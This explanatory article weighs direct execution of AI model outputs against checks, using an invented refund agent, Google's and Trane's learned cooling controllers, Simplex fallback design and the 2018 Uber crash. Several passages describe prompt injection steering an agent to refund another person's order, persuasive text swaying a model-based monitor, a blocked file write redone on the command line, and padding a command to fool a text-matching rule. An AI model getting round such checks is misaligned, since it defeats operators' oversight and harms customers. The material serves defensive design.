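# Acting on model outputs directly or checking them first: engineering trade-offs in deployed AI systems

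## What stands between a model's output and an action

An AI model produces a number, a label or a piece of text. That output has no effect until other software acts on it, for example by sending a temperature setting to a chiller, a braking command to a car or a refund order to a bank. Engineers who deploy a model must choose between direct execution and a check. In direct execution, software carries out the model's output and no separate component can stop or change it. A check is any component between the output and the action that can block, change or delay the action. It may be a line of code that compares an amount with a limit, a second AI model, or a clerk who approves or rejects the action. Most checks enforce a policy, a written statement of which actions an organisation allows, for whom and under what conditions.

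Executing a model's output directly and checking it first are both widely used. Direct execution is fast and cheap, but it carries out the model's mistakes as quickly as its good decisions. A check lets through some share of harmful actions (its miss rate) and blocks some share of harmless ones (its false-block rate). It also adds delay and expense to every action, including the great majority that need no checking.

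Much recent writing on the subject concerns agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request from the model for software to run a command or function.

### One refund, two routes

Take an invented online shop whose agent answers customers on its website. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and outputs this tool call:

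`issue_refund(order="A-1043", amount=480.00, currency="USD")`

Under direct execution, the program around the model recognises the function's name, reads the three values and passes them to the payment system with the shop's credentials. Within a second or two, the payment system sends $480 to the customer's card. The refund goes through just as quickly if the machine cost $48 and the model misplaced the decimal point, or if order A-1043 belongs to someone else and the customer's message contained a line telling the agent to refund it anyway. Such text, in a message, document or web page, is a prompt injection when a model wrongly follows it as an instruction.

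Four checks can be placed between the model's call and the refund. A format check confirms that the order number fits the shop's numbering scheme, that the amount is positive and that the shop trades in the currency. The call passes. A spending limit lets the agent refund up to $200 alone and up to $500 with a person's approval, but no more, so the $480 call passes with a flag for approval. An ownership check looks up the order in the shop's database and compares its owner with the logged-in customer. The check must take the customer's identity from the login session, because an identity copied from the model's output would prove nothing. Finally, an approval prompt asks a person to allow one proposed action before it runs. A clerk sees the order, the amount and the customer's photograph of the machine, then approves the refund, and the money is sent perhaps twenty minutes after the customer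 wrote.

The format check would have stopped an amount written out in words, the spending limit would have stopped a refund of $4,800, and the ownership check would have stopped a refund on a stranger's order. The misplaced decimal point gets past all three because $480 is a well-formed amount, under the limit, and on the right customer's order. The clerk might notice the error if the screen shows the price. A rule comparing the refund with the price paid would также catch it, but this shop didn't write one. A photograph taken from the internet would probably get past both the clerk and the automated checks.

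A check can do more than accept or reject an output. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a permission layer that can allow a tool call, deny it, require approval for it, or transform it. In the shop, transforming the call could mean paying $48 instead of $480. The system also needs a fallback, the simpler controller or procedure that takes over when a check rejects the model's output. The shop's fallback is a queue for human staff.

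Accounts differ on how often agents act on model outputs without checks. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, write that most current agent software executes the model's tool calls with little or no control point in between. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's Claude models. Of these, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Both claims can be true, because Yuan and colleagues describe what software libraries provide, and a company may add its own checks. However, Claude classified the calls from the context of single calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

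### Four places to intervene

The shop's four checks all judge a proposed action just before it runs. Engineers can also act earlier, by restricting what the model can propose. If the refund tool takes only an order number and always pays back the price on record, the model can't request a refund of $4,800, which rules out the decimal-point error. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer puts before every conversation, is a much weaker restriction. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) built a demonstration refund agent and considered a customer with a $149 order who demands $10,000. They call a prompt rule against refunds above the order total a "soft constraint", since prompt injection can bypass it and a model update can change how the agent treats it. Training can make a model less inclined to propose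 harmful actions, but Anthropic notes in its guidance on trustworthy agents that people can still exploit a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

Limiting what an action can reach doesn't require anyone to understand the individual action. The shop can give its agent a payment credential that allows refunds only to the original card and caps them at $2,000 a day. The cap can't identify a bad refund, but it limits the total loss from bad refunds, including kinds that no one foresaw. The credential is an example of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it, applies the same idea to code that an agent writes and runs. In a paper on agent security for companies, OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's access where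 possible and applying stronger controls as the potential impact grows.

The remaining option is to detect errors after the action and undo them. For example, staff can compare the day's refunds with returned goods and reverse the wrong ones. This is often the main protection for a system with direct execution, and it can be a good one. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The company also argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, saying they add friction without necessarily adding safety. However, someone has to notice an error in time to undo it, and a log showing that a table was deleted isn't enough to restore it.

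Databases have long used an approach that falls between judging an action and undoing it. The system holds the effects of actions in a staging area and validates them together before making them final. *Kairos* (2026) applies this to agents and argues that validating at the end adds less overhead than blocking at each proposal when violations are rare. The shop could let its agent issue refunds all day and release the money at six o'clock, after checking the whole batch against the orders. The system must then tell the agent about any refund it refused, or the agent will continue as if the customer had the money.

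### Rules, classifiers and people

One way to check actions individually is with fixed rules, which give the same answer to the same input, run in milliseconds, and can be read by anyone. Yuan and colleagues' tool searches the text inside each tool call for 22 patterns typical of attacks, then applies written policies. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques, but they concede that this is weak evidence of how the tool would handle unknown ones. It also stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition of the sort that attackers use.

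A rule checks only for what its author specified. In Saboo and Dong's demonstration, one rule blocks any update to the orders table whose text does not contain "149.00". It correctly stops a command that sets the refund to 10000.00, but it would allow the same command if someone added "149.00" in a comment at the end. A production rule would read the amount properly, but this weakness is typical of rules that match text when they should compare values.

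Learned classifiers, usually language models instructed to judge, can handle questions that are hard to reduce to written rules, such as whether a customer's message describes damage at all. *Tether* (2026) reports that many agent products already use a second model to review commands before they run. However, a classifier's verdicts on the same case can vary. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, ran its classifier repeatedly on the same test cases to find unstable ones. A case that came out as "allow" six times and "block" four usually meant that the written policy or prompt was too vague.

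Human reviewers can use information from outside the system, for example by phoning the customer. They are also slow and expensive, and someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them (the Claude Code case includes measurements of this). In practice, designers combine human review with fixed rules and model-based checks. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* recommends combining deterministic controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. At Cursor, lists of permitted commands and sandboxing cover many commands, so the classifier reviews only a small share.

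Any of these checks can break down. The database behind the ownership check may go offline, the classifier may return gibberish, or the clerk may be unavailable. A check fails open if the action then goes ahead and fails closed if the action stops. Failing closed seems the easy choice for refunds, since a customer can wait an hour, whereas a spending limit that disappears during outages gives a thief a reason to cause one. Yuan and colleagues chose to fail closed at a point that attackers may well probe. Their tool unpacks nested data to a depth of 32 levels and treats the call as suspicious if anything lies deeper, rather than relying on the part it could read. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) had already made "fail-safe defaults" a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it.

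A system can fail closed by doing nothing only if doing nothing is safe. It isn't safe for a moving car waiting on a check, or for the cooling plant of a data center with running servers. In these systems, failing closed requires a fallback that keeps the machine under control, and the fallback needs as much engineering as the check.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard against which security engineers measure a check dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted to let users with different security clearances share one computer, and found that a hostile user with ordinary access could take over any commercial operating system of the day. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed as the remedy a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. He set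 out three requirements for the mechanism and a reason for each:

- It must be tamper-proof, because if someone can alter it, nothing it decides is reliable.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that escapes it becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

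Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, stated the size requirement more bluntly, writing that the mechanism "must be capable of being proved to be correct". His example was the Honeywell 635 computer, which confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that protection while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

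Checks on agents can fail these requirements. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems (ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode) and reports experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Access checks sat inside individual tools, so they were not always invoked. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write went through on the command line. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own tool, which offers no protection against calls made outside the software it monitors. Rules in the prompt do worst, and Li and colleagues judge that they meet none of Anderson's requirements.

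Engineers can ensure that a learned judge is always invoked by routing every action through it. Whether it can be made tamper-proof is less certain. An operator can secure the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. But Li and colleagues found that a model-based permission monitor receives text that the agent controls, and an attacker who can place persuasive text there may change the verdict without touching the weights. A learned judge cannot at present meet the requirement for verification, because a large language model has billions of weights and no known method proves that it will return the right verdict on every possible input. Testing only estimates the miss rate on the test cases, which falls short of the verification Anderson asked for.

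Fixed rules do not automatically meet the standard. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compares its own rule-based check with Anderson's list and reports that the check is only partly tamper-proof and that an adversary can evade its core text matching. *Tether* goes further towards proof by building its policy language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Such a proof shows that the program enforces the policy as written, but not that the policy covers everything it should.

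How much this counts against learned judges depends on their purpose. Anderson wanted grounds for certifying that a spy with a terminal could not get at military secrets, and a judge that fails on unpredictable inputs is close to useless for that. A shop wants to lose less money on refunds, and its hardest question is whether a customer is honest, which no short rule can answer. *Kairos* argues more generally that whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only release or refuse must err towards stopping legitimate work or towards letting attacks through. A judge with a known, mediocre miss rate may therefore still be worth having, depending on the costs.

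### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful and L the loss if it runs. Without a check, the average loss per action is pL. With a check whose miss rate is m, the harmful actions that slip through still cost pmL. The operator also pays for harmless actions that the check stops, (1 − p)fc, where f is the false-block rate and c the cost of one false block, and pays k to run the check on each action. Adding the check lowers the total when

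p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)fc + k

For a hypothetical shop, suppose that one refund in 10,000 is harmful, that the check misses 20% of those and stops 0.5% of the harmless ones, that each false block costs $1 in staff time, and that running the check costs one cent. If a harmful refund loses the shop L dollars, the check saves an average of 0.0001 × 0.8 × L, or 0.00008L, per refund. It costs about $0.015 per refund, made up of half a cent for false blocks and one cent for running the check. The saving equals the cost when L is about $190. If a wrong refund costs the shop $480, the check saves 3.8 cents per refund and costs 1.5 cents. If the shop can recover three quarters of its wrong refunds afterwards, L falls to $120 and direct execution becomes cheaper.

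The break-even loss moves a great deal when one input changes and the others stay put:

| Change from the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | about $190 |
| Harmful actions are ten times as common (p = 1 in 1,000) | about $19 |
| The check misses 60% of harmful actions | about $375 |
| A false block costs $10 | about $750 |
| A person does the checking, at $1 per action | about $12,600 |

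Paying a clerk to check every refund is therefore a poor investment for this shop. It makes more economic sense to have the clerk check only refunds selected by cheap rules. If one in a hundred of those is harmful, the clerk's work breaks even when each harmful refund would lose the shop about $126.

The harm from a false block is easy to underestimate, because one refusal can ruin a task of many steps. Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of tool calls against simulated tools, turned a fifth of the eligible calls into misuse, and compared five levels of policy. Format checks alone blocked none of the violations. The strictest level blocked 68% of violations and 6.7% of harmless calls, while the share of tasks completed fell from 36% under direct execution to 7%. Such a high rate of misuse exaggerates the damage, and some of those tasks may have failed because the policy rightly stopped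 a harmful step. Even so, if false blocks occur independently at a rate of 6.7%, a task of twenty harmless calls will finish without a block only about one time in four.

The formula also omits the harm caused by delay. Waiting twenty minutes for a refund does almost no harm, but a correct braking command that arrives a second late may be no more useful than one that a check blocked. For such systems, the right-hand side should include the harm from delaying each approved action, which can outweigh all the other terms on that side.

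It also treats p and m as fixed, although both can shift once the check is in place. Developers who know that a clerk reviews refunds may test the agent less, and a clerk who knows that a refund has already passed three automatic checks may look at it less closely. A model can also come to depend on a check if its training penalises only the harmful actions that get through, because nothing in that training teaches it to stop proposing the ones that the check catches. Attackers also make harmful actions more likely to get through, since anyone who finds a message that works will send it again.

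Multiplying the miss rates of several checks gives their joint miss rate only if their errors are independent. Two checks that each miss 20% of harmful actions would then jointly miss 4%. Even so, the second check has fewer harmful actions left to catch, and in the shop's example it is worth its cost only when the loss from a harmful action exceeds about $930. If both checks miss exactly the same cases, the joint miss rate stays at 20% and no loss would justify paying for the second. Two language models that read the same customer's message are likely to share many of their misses. An ownership check that reads the shop's database is more likely to make independent errors, because nothing the customer writes can change the record it reads.

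## Cooling Google's data centres: from advice to direct control within limits

A data centre's servers give off heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove. A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water, and a cooling tower passes heat to the outside air through evaporation. Operators control these machines mainly through setpoints, the target values each machine maintains, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. The most efficient combination of setpoints changes with the weather and the load, and there are too many combinations to try them all, so most plants run on fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience. These rules keep the plant running but miss some energy savings, and Google trained a model to find those savings. The model only gave advice at first, but two years later it was setting the controls.

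### Advice that operators carried out

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described the advisory system, which Google built with DeepMind, its AI research company. They trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went to the computing equipment. Two further groups of networks predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check its recommendations against the operating limits.

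At that stage, a recommendation had no effect until an operator acted on it, so a person checked every action. In a test at a live data centre, PUE dropped sharply when staff turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Evans and Gao reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy and a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used for everything except computing. Both percentages describe the same saving, but the second is smaller because overhead also includes electrical losses and other energy use that better cooling doesn't reduce.

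The 40% figure comes from a company blog post that shows one "typical day" of testing and doesn't include the test's length. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

### Direct control every five minutes

The operators prompted the change. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. In the cost formula, their time was part of k, the cost of checking each action.

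The system that replaced the manual work runs a cycle every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

1. Software in Google's cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software drops actions in which it has low confidence and any that would break a list of safety constraints defined by the data centre's operators. Of the rest, it picks the actions with the lowest predicted energy use.
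4. It sends those actions to the data centre.
5. The local control system compares the instructions with its own constraints and, if they pass, carries them out.

Google calls this direct control, but a check in the cloud and another on site can each stop an action before it is carried out. Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification. Its value depends on how different the two layers are. The local check would still work if a bug in the cloud software disabled the check there, or if an instruction was garbled on its way to the site. All instructions to the machines also pass through the local system, so it comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that a monitor must always be invoked. However, if both layers rely on the same faulty thermometer, both will approve the same bad action. Neither layer would catch a danger that the operators left off both lists.

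Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including the confidence estimates and the two-layer verification. The other six deal with problems that arise after an action is carried out, or with the loss of the learned controller. The system monitors continuously for broken constraints and, if it finds one, switches automatically to a neutral state, making the transfer gradually to avoid sudden changes in the plant. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and an operator can override the AI at any time.

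People therefore kept control of the system but stopped approving individual actions. An operator who would have questioned an odd setpoint in 2016 might not have seen it in 2018 until after the plant had begun to respond. It is hard to judge from outside whether the automatic checks made up for this, because Gamble and Gao don't report how often either layer rejected an action or how often the system fell back. Without those counts, readers can't calculate a miss rate or a false-block rate. Gamble and Gao do report that the system was running safely in several data centres.

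### Why the savings don't give the price of the limits

Direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% over the historical baseline at launch and by around 30% nine months later. Google measured efficiency in kilowatts per ton of cooling (one ton removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat). Over those nine months the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million, and Gamble and Gao credit the additional data for the gain. They say they deliberately confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

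The difference between the 40% reduction reported in 2016 and the 30% reported in 2018 doesn't show how much the limits reduced the savings. The 2016 figure is the reduction in total cooling energy, which falls if the plant cools more efficiently or simply cools less. The 2018 figure is the reduction in kilowatts per ton, which measures only efficiency. In 2016 Google switched the recommendations on and off at one data centre, while in 2018 it compared months of operation at several sites with past performance. The model, its training data and the way its decisions reached the plant had also changed. To isolate the effect of the limits, Google would have had to run the same controller on the same plant under wide and narrow limits in turn, in comparable weather, and it published no such test.

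Some indirect evidence suggests that limits on the system can reduce energy savings. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was surprised when the system used winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Limits copied from past practice would have prevented this.

### Discarding risky actions before choosing one

The 2018 post mentions the uncertainty check but doesn't explain how it works. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the best public account of the method. It is a report by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that lead to high reward over time, and in this case the software was rewarded for low energy use. The team controlled the chiller plants of two commercial facilities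 with an algorithm similar to the one used in Google's data centres.

An action in these plants is a set of twelve values, such as the temperature setpoint of each chiller, the number of pumps running and the flow of water. Every five minutes, the controller generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy all the constraints on the settings. Software can guarantee these constraints because it only has to compare each proposed value with a permitted range. Constraints on later sensor readings, such as a maximum water temperature, are harder to guarantee because the readings also depend on the weather and the plant's response, so the controller has to predict them.

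It gets one from ten neural networks with the same design. Each started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order, so they disagree most where the data gave them little guidance. For every candidate action the controller takes the mean of the ten predictions, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, as a measure of disagreement. It keeps the action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

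where u is the limit and α is a multiplier that sets how cautious the filter is.

Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F and α is 2. For one action, the networks predict 43.8°F with a standard deviation of 0.4°F. Adding twice the standard deviation gives 44.6°F, so the action passes. For another, they predict 43.2°F with a standard deviation of 1.2°F, which gives 45.6°F, so the controller discards it. Although the second prediction is cooler, the networks' predictions vary enough that the temperature might exceed the limit. In the trials, Luo and colleagues set α to 1, which would have given 44.4°F for the second action and let it pass.

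The controller then ranks the actions that passed the filter by predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty, and usually picks the best. In 5% of cycles it explores by choosing randomly from these same actions, favouring promising ones for which the networks' predictions differ, because it learns more from trying them.

Under this arrangement, most false blocks do little harm. When a check blocks an agent's tool call, the whole task may fail, as it often did in Sigdel and Baral's experiment. Here, a wrongly discarded action is one of 100,000, and the controller takes the next best, so the loss is the difference in energy use between the two. That difference can still add up, because the most energy-efficient way to run a plant is often close to a limit. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, the controller was pushing the supply water temperature towards its maximum of 45°F.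 A larger α would have kept the temperature further below that maximum and reduced the saving.

The standard deviation captures uncertainty only when the ten networks' predictions differ. All ten learned from the same plant's data, so they can all make the same wrong prediction. Something close to this happened early in the project. The old rule-based controller had hardly varied its settings, so networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant and ignored the proposed action. Their predictions on past data looked good, but a network that ignores the action gives every candidate the same prediction, so a filter that relies on it can't separate safe settings from dangerous ones.

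Luo and colleagues caught the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with a few dozen relationships known from engineering and past data. For example, running two chillers under a light load should use more energy than running one. They fixed the fault by cutting the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, using different inputs for different predictions, and training only on data from the learned controller, which meant leaving out about ten times as much data from the old one.

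### Limits that nobody had written down

The filter needed limits written as inequalities. The facility managers could tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. The team worked with them and with Trane to define 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Some were complex; for example, the upper limit on one temperature was calculated from six other quantities that could change over time, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

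Constraints that are each reasonable can be impossible to satisfy together. Hypothetically, one rule might require a chiller setpoint of 44°F or lower to keep a clinic comfortable, while another forbids anything below 45°F to protect the machine, so no setting obeys both. In some cycles of the live trials, the filters removed every candidate, leaving the controller nothing to send. Control then went back to the old rules while the team worked out with Trane which constraints conflicted and changed them.

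A limit that is merely too tight is harder to notice, because the controller still produces an action. Luo and colleagues found several such limits by comparing the new controller's decisions with those of the old rule-based one. The old controller had sometimes taken actions that the new one would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed them. Trane agreed to relax those limits. Without an older controller for comparison, the team would probably have missed some of them.

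The team wrote fixed rules for how many chillers to run and let the model choose the remaining settings. The plant's chillers were not to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required confidence that the others could provide enough cooling for that long, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### The two trials

One trial took place at a university, where the plant cooled several campus buildings, and the other at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one alternated daily, so that both would operate in similar weather and weekly patterns of use. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller would still be affecting the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. This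 is a much stronger design than Google's comparison with past performance.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Luo and colleagues think the saving over an average plant would be greater, because Trane had tuned its own rules before the trials began. But both trials ran in the changeable months between warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved less when the weather was hot and the load high, because it had fewer options with the machines near full capacity. The average saving over a full year that included a hot summer could therefore be different.

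The learned controller kept sensor readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules, which served as the fallback. In some periods both violated the limits because the limits were too tight. If the team had counted only the learned controller's violations, the results would have looked like evidence against it.

These trials also don't show how much the constraints reduced the savings. Luo and colleagues couldn't test versions of the controller with single features removed, because each version would have needed its own long run in varied weather.

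### Switching while the fallback can still help

At both Google's and Trane's sites, conventional rules take over if the learned controller fails. This protects the plant only if the switch comes early enough for the rules to bring it back under control. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general design for this problem in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, a simple controller that engineers can verify stands by, and a decision module chooses between them.

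Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proven correct. The fast program has a set time to finish and may rearrange the items but not alter them. A short routine then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The answer is always correct and usually quick, even though the fast program is unverified.

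A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, since there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's decision module instead checks what state the command would lead to, and rejects any command that might make the system unstable. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Engineers can't verify the neural network in a learned controller, but with this design they only have to verify the decision module and the fallback controller.

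The decision module must switch to the fallback before the system reaches a limit. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes a car driving at three metres a second towards a wall three metres away. The car is safe at that moment, but a second later it has crashed. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a condition that engineers can calculate: a state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the system within its limits from then on. The module must switch while the system is still in a recoverable state. Because it checks only at intervals, it needs a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

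Take an invented server room that must stay at or below 27°C. In the worst case its temperature rises by 0.2°C a minute, and the fallback needs ten minutes to take hold. During those ten minutes the room can warm by 2°C, so it is recoverable only up to 25°C. If the module checks every five minutes, the room can warm by another 1°C between checks. The module must therefore switch at 24°C:

27 − 0.2 × (10 + 5) = 24

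If the room is just under 24°C at one check, the module leaves the learned controller running. By the next check, five minutes later, the room could be at nearly 25°C, and it could reach nearly 27°C in the ten minutes the fallback takes to stop the rise. Checking every minute reduces the extra margin to 0.2°C, so the module can switch to the fallback at 24.8°C instead.

A faster fallback helps more. If it took effect in five minutes, the module could wait until 25°C to switch, even with checks five minutes apart. Mehmood and colleagues design their fallback to move towards safer states as quickly as possible so that the complex controller can stay in control more of the time. In a cooling plant, more time under the learned controller saves more energy, so the operator has a financial reason to improve the fallback.

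Returning control requires a stricter threshold than taking it away. If the module handed the room back at 23.9°C, it might have to take control again within a minute, and the plant would flip between two controllers. Mehmood and colleagues hand control back only when the system is several checking intervals away from leaving the recoverable states. With a margin of three intervals, the server-room module would wait until the temperature fell below 22°C. Even at the worst rate of rise, the room would then take ten minutes to get back to 24°C. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also requires the fallback to have been in control long enough for the system to settle. Trane used a simpler rule, under which a learned controller that had lost control could resume only when someone flipped a switch.

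All these calculations assume that engineers know the worst rate of change and what the fallback can do. If a failed pump lets the room warm by 0.4°C a minute, a threshold of 24°C is too high. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo notes that engineers may have to find the recoverable states by experiment when no precise model of a plant exists, as is typical in chemical processing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback can recover. Some of the designs it reviews use several fallbacks instead of one to avoid unnecessary caution.

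Faulty sensors are a separate weakness. Crenshaw points out that an early Simplex prototype, which balanced a pendulum upright, couldn't have prevented a fall caused by a bad sensor. At one of the Trane plants, the chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main supply thermometer, whose reading was used for the 45°F limit. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply water to 45°F on the main thermometer. A rule that applied the 45°F limit to the chiller's setpoint would have blocked this harmless action. But if the main thermometer had been wrong, the controller would have adapted to the error, and the check on the supply temperature would have passed the result.

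Neither Google's system nor Trane's offers the guarantee that Simplex is meant to provide. Both fall back automatically only after the controller has broken a constraint (at Trane's sites, by more than a tolerable amount), whereas Simplex switches before the system can reach a dangerous state. At Trane's sites, the fallback also sometimes exceeded the limits. Switching late can be adequate if the constraint is well short of the point where real damage begins, as 24°C is short of 27°C. It was probably adequate for the two commercial facilities, where Luo and colleagues say that some small violation was acceptable. In a plant where a single violation could destroy equipment, operators would need either a wider margin or a fallback with proven behaviour.

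### Learned cooling control since 2025

Learned controllers have also saved energy outside Google. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 reported savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and so avoids trial and error on live equipment. There are still few published deployments compared with the number of proposed algorithms. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says that deep reinforcement learning is at an early stage of use in production-scale data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the algorithms.

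The same review reports a comparison of two ways to limit overheating. One subtracts points from the controller's reward during training whenever the temperature goes too high. The other uses separate software to correct the controller's proposed action before it runs. A system that combined this correction with initial training by imitation had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on the reward, and it still saved a substantial amount of power. This favours correcting the output, although the imitation training may account for part of the improvement.

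Another approach is to test an action in a simulation before sending it to the plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* proposes doing this in real time with a digital twin, a simulation of a particular plant. The Trane team had no accurate simulator and had to learn from the buildings themselves, at about 300 data points a day. A simulator would have let them test a setting without applying it to a building, but any errors in the simulator would have carried over to the test results.

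*LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated tests for controlling liquid-cooled computers, proposes moving to live control in stages. Developers would first train the controller and build its safety rules in simulation, then test it with real hardware. Next, it would run in "shadow mode" at a working data centre, reading live sensors and computing decisions that the software only logs for comparison with the existing controller's. This stage carries no risk to the plant and could reveal limits that are too tight, as comparing decisions did at Trane's sites. But it can't show how the plant would have responded to actions that never ran, so the controller would then get limited, supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant before any wider deployment.

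## Uber's 2018 fatal crash: a filter that delayed braking

A check on a car's driving software has far less time to work than a check on a cooling controller, because a server room takes minutes to overheat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but a filter meant to suppress false alarms held back hard braking for one second.

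The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign blame. The car had three possible sources of emergency braking: Uber's software, Volvo's built-in system, and a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. None of them braked before the impact.

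### Five seconds of changing classifications

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then had to classify her and predict her path, using radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
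| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
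| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking from left to right the whole time. A few successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It then used the typical behavior of the new class, predicting that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered them and trained for them.

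At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. These errors had used up 4.4 seconds, much longer than the filter would take.

### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The delay also gave the safety driver a chance to take over. If the hazard remained, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

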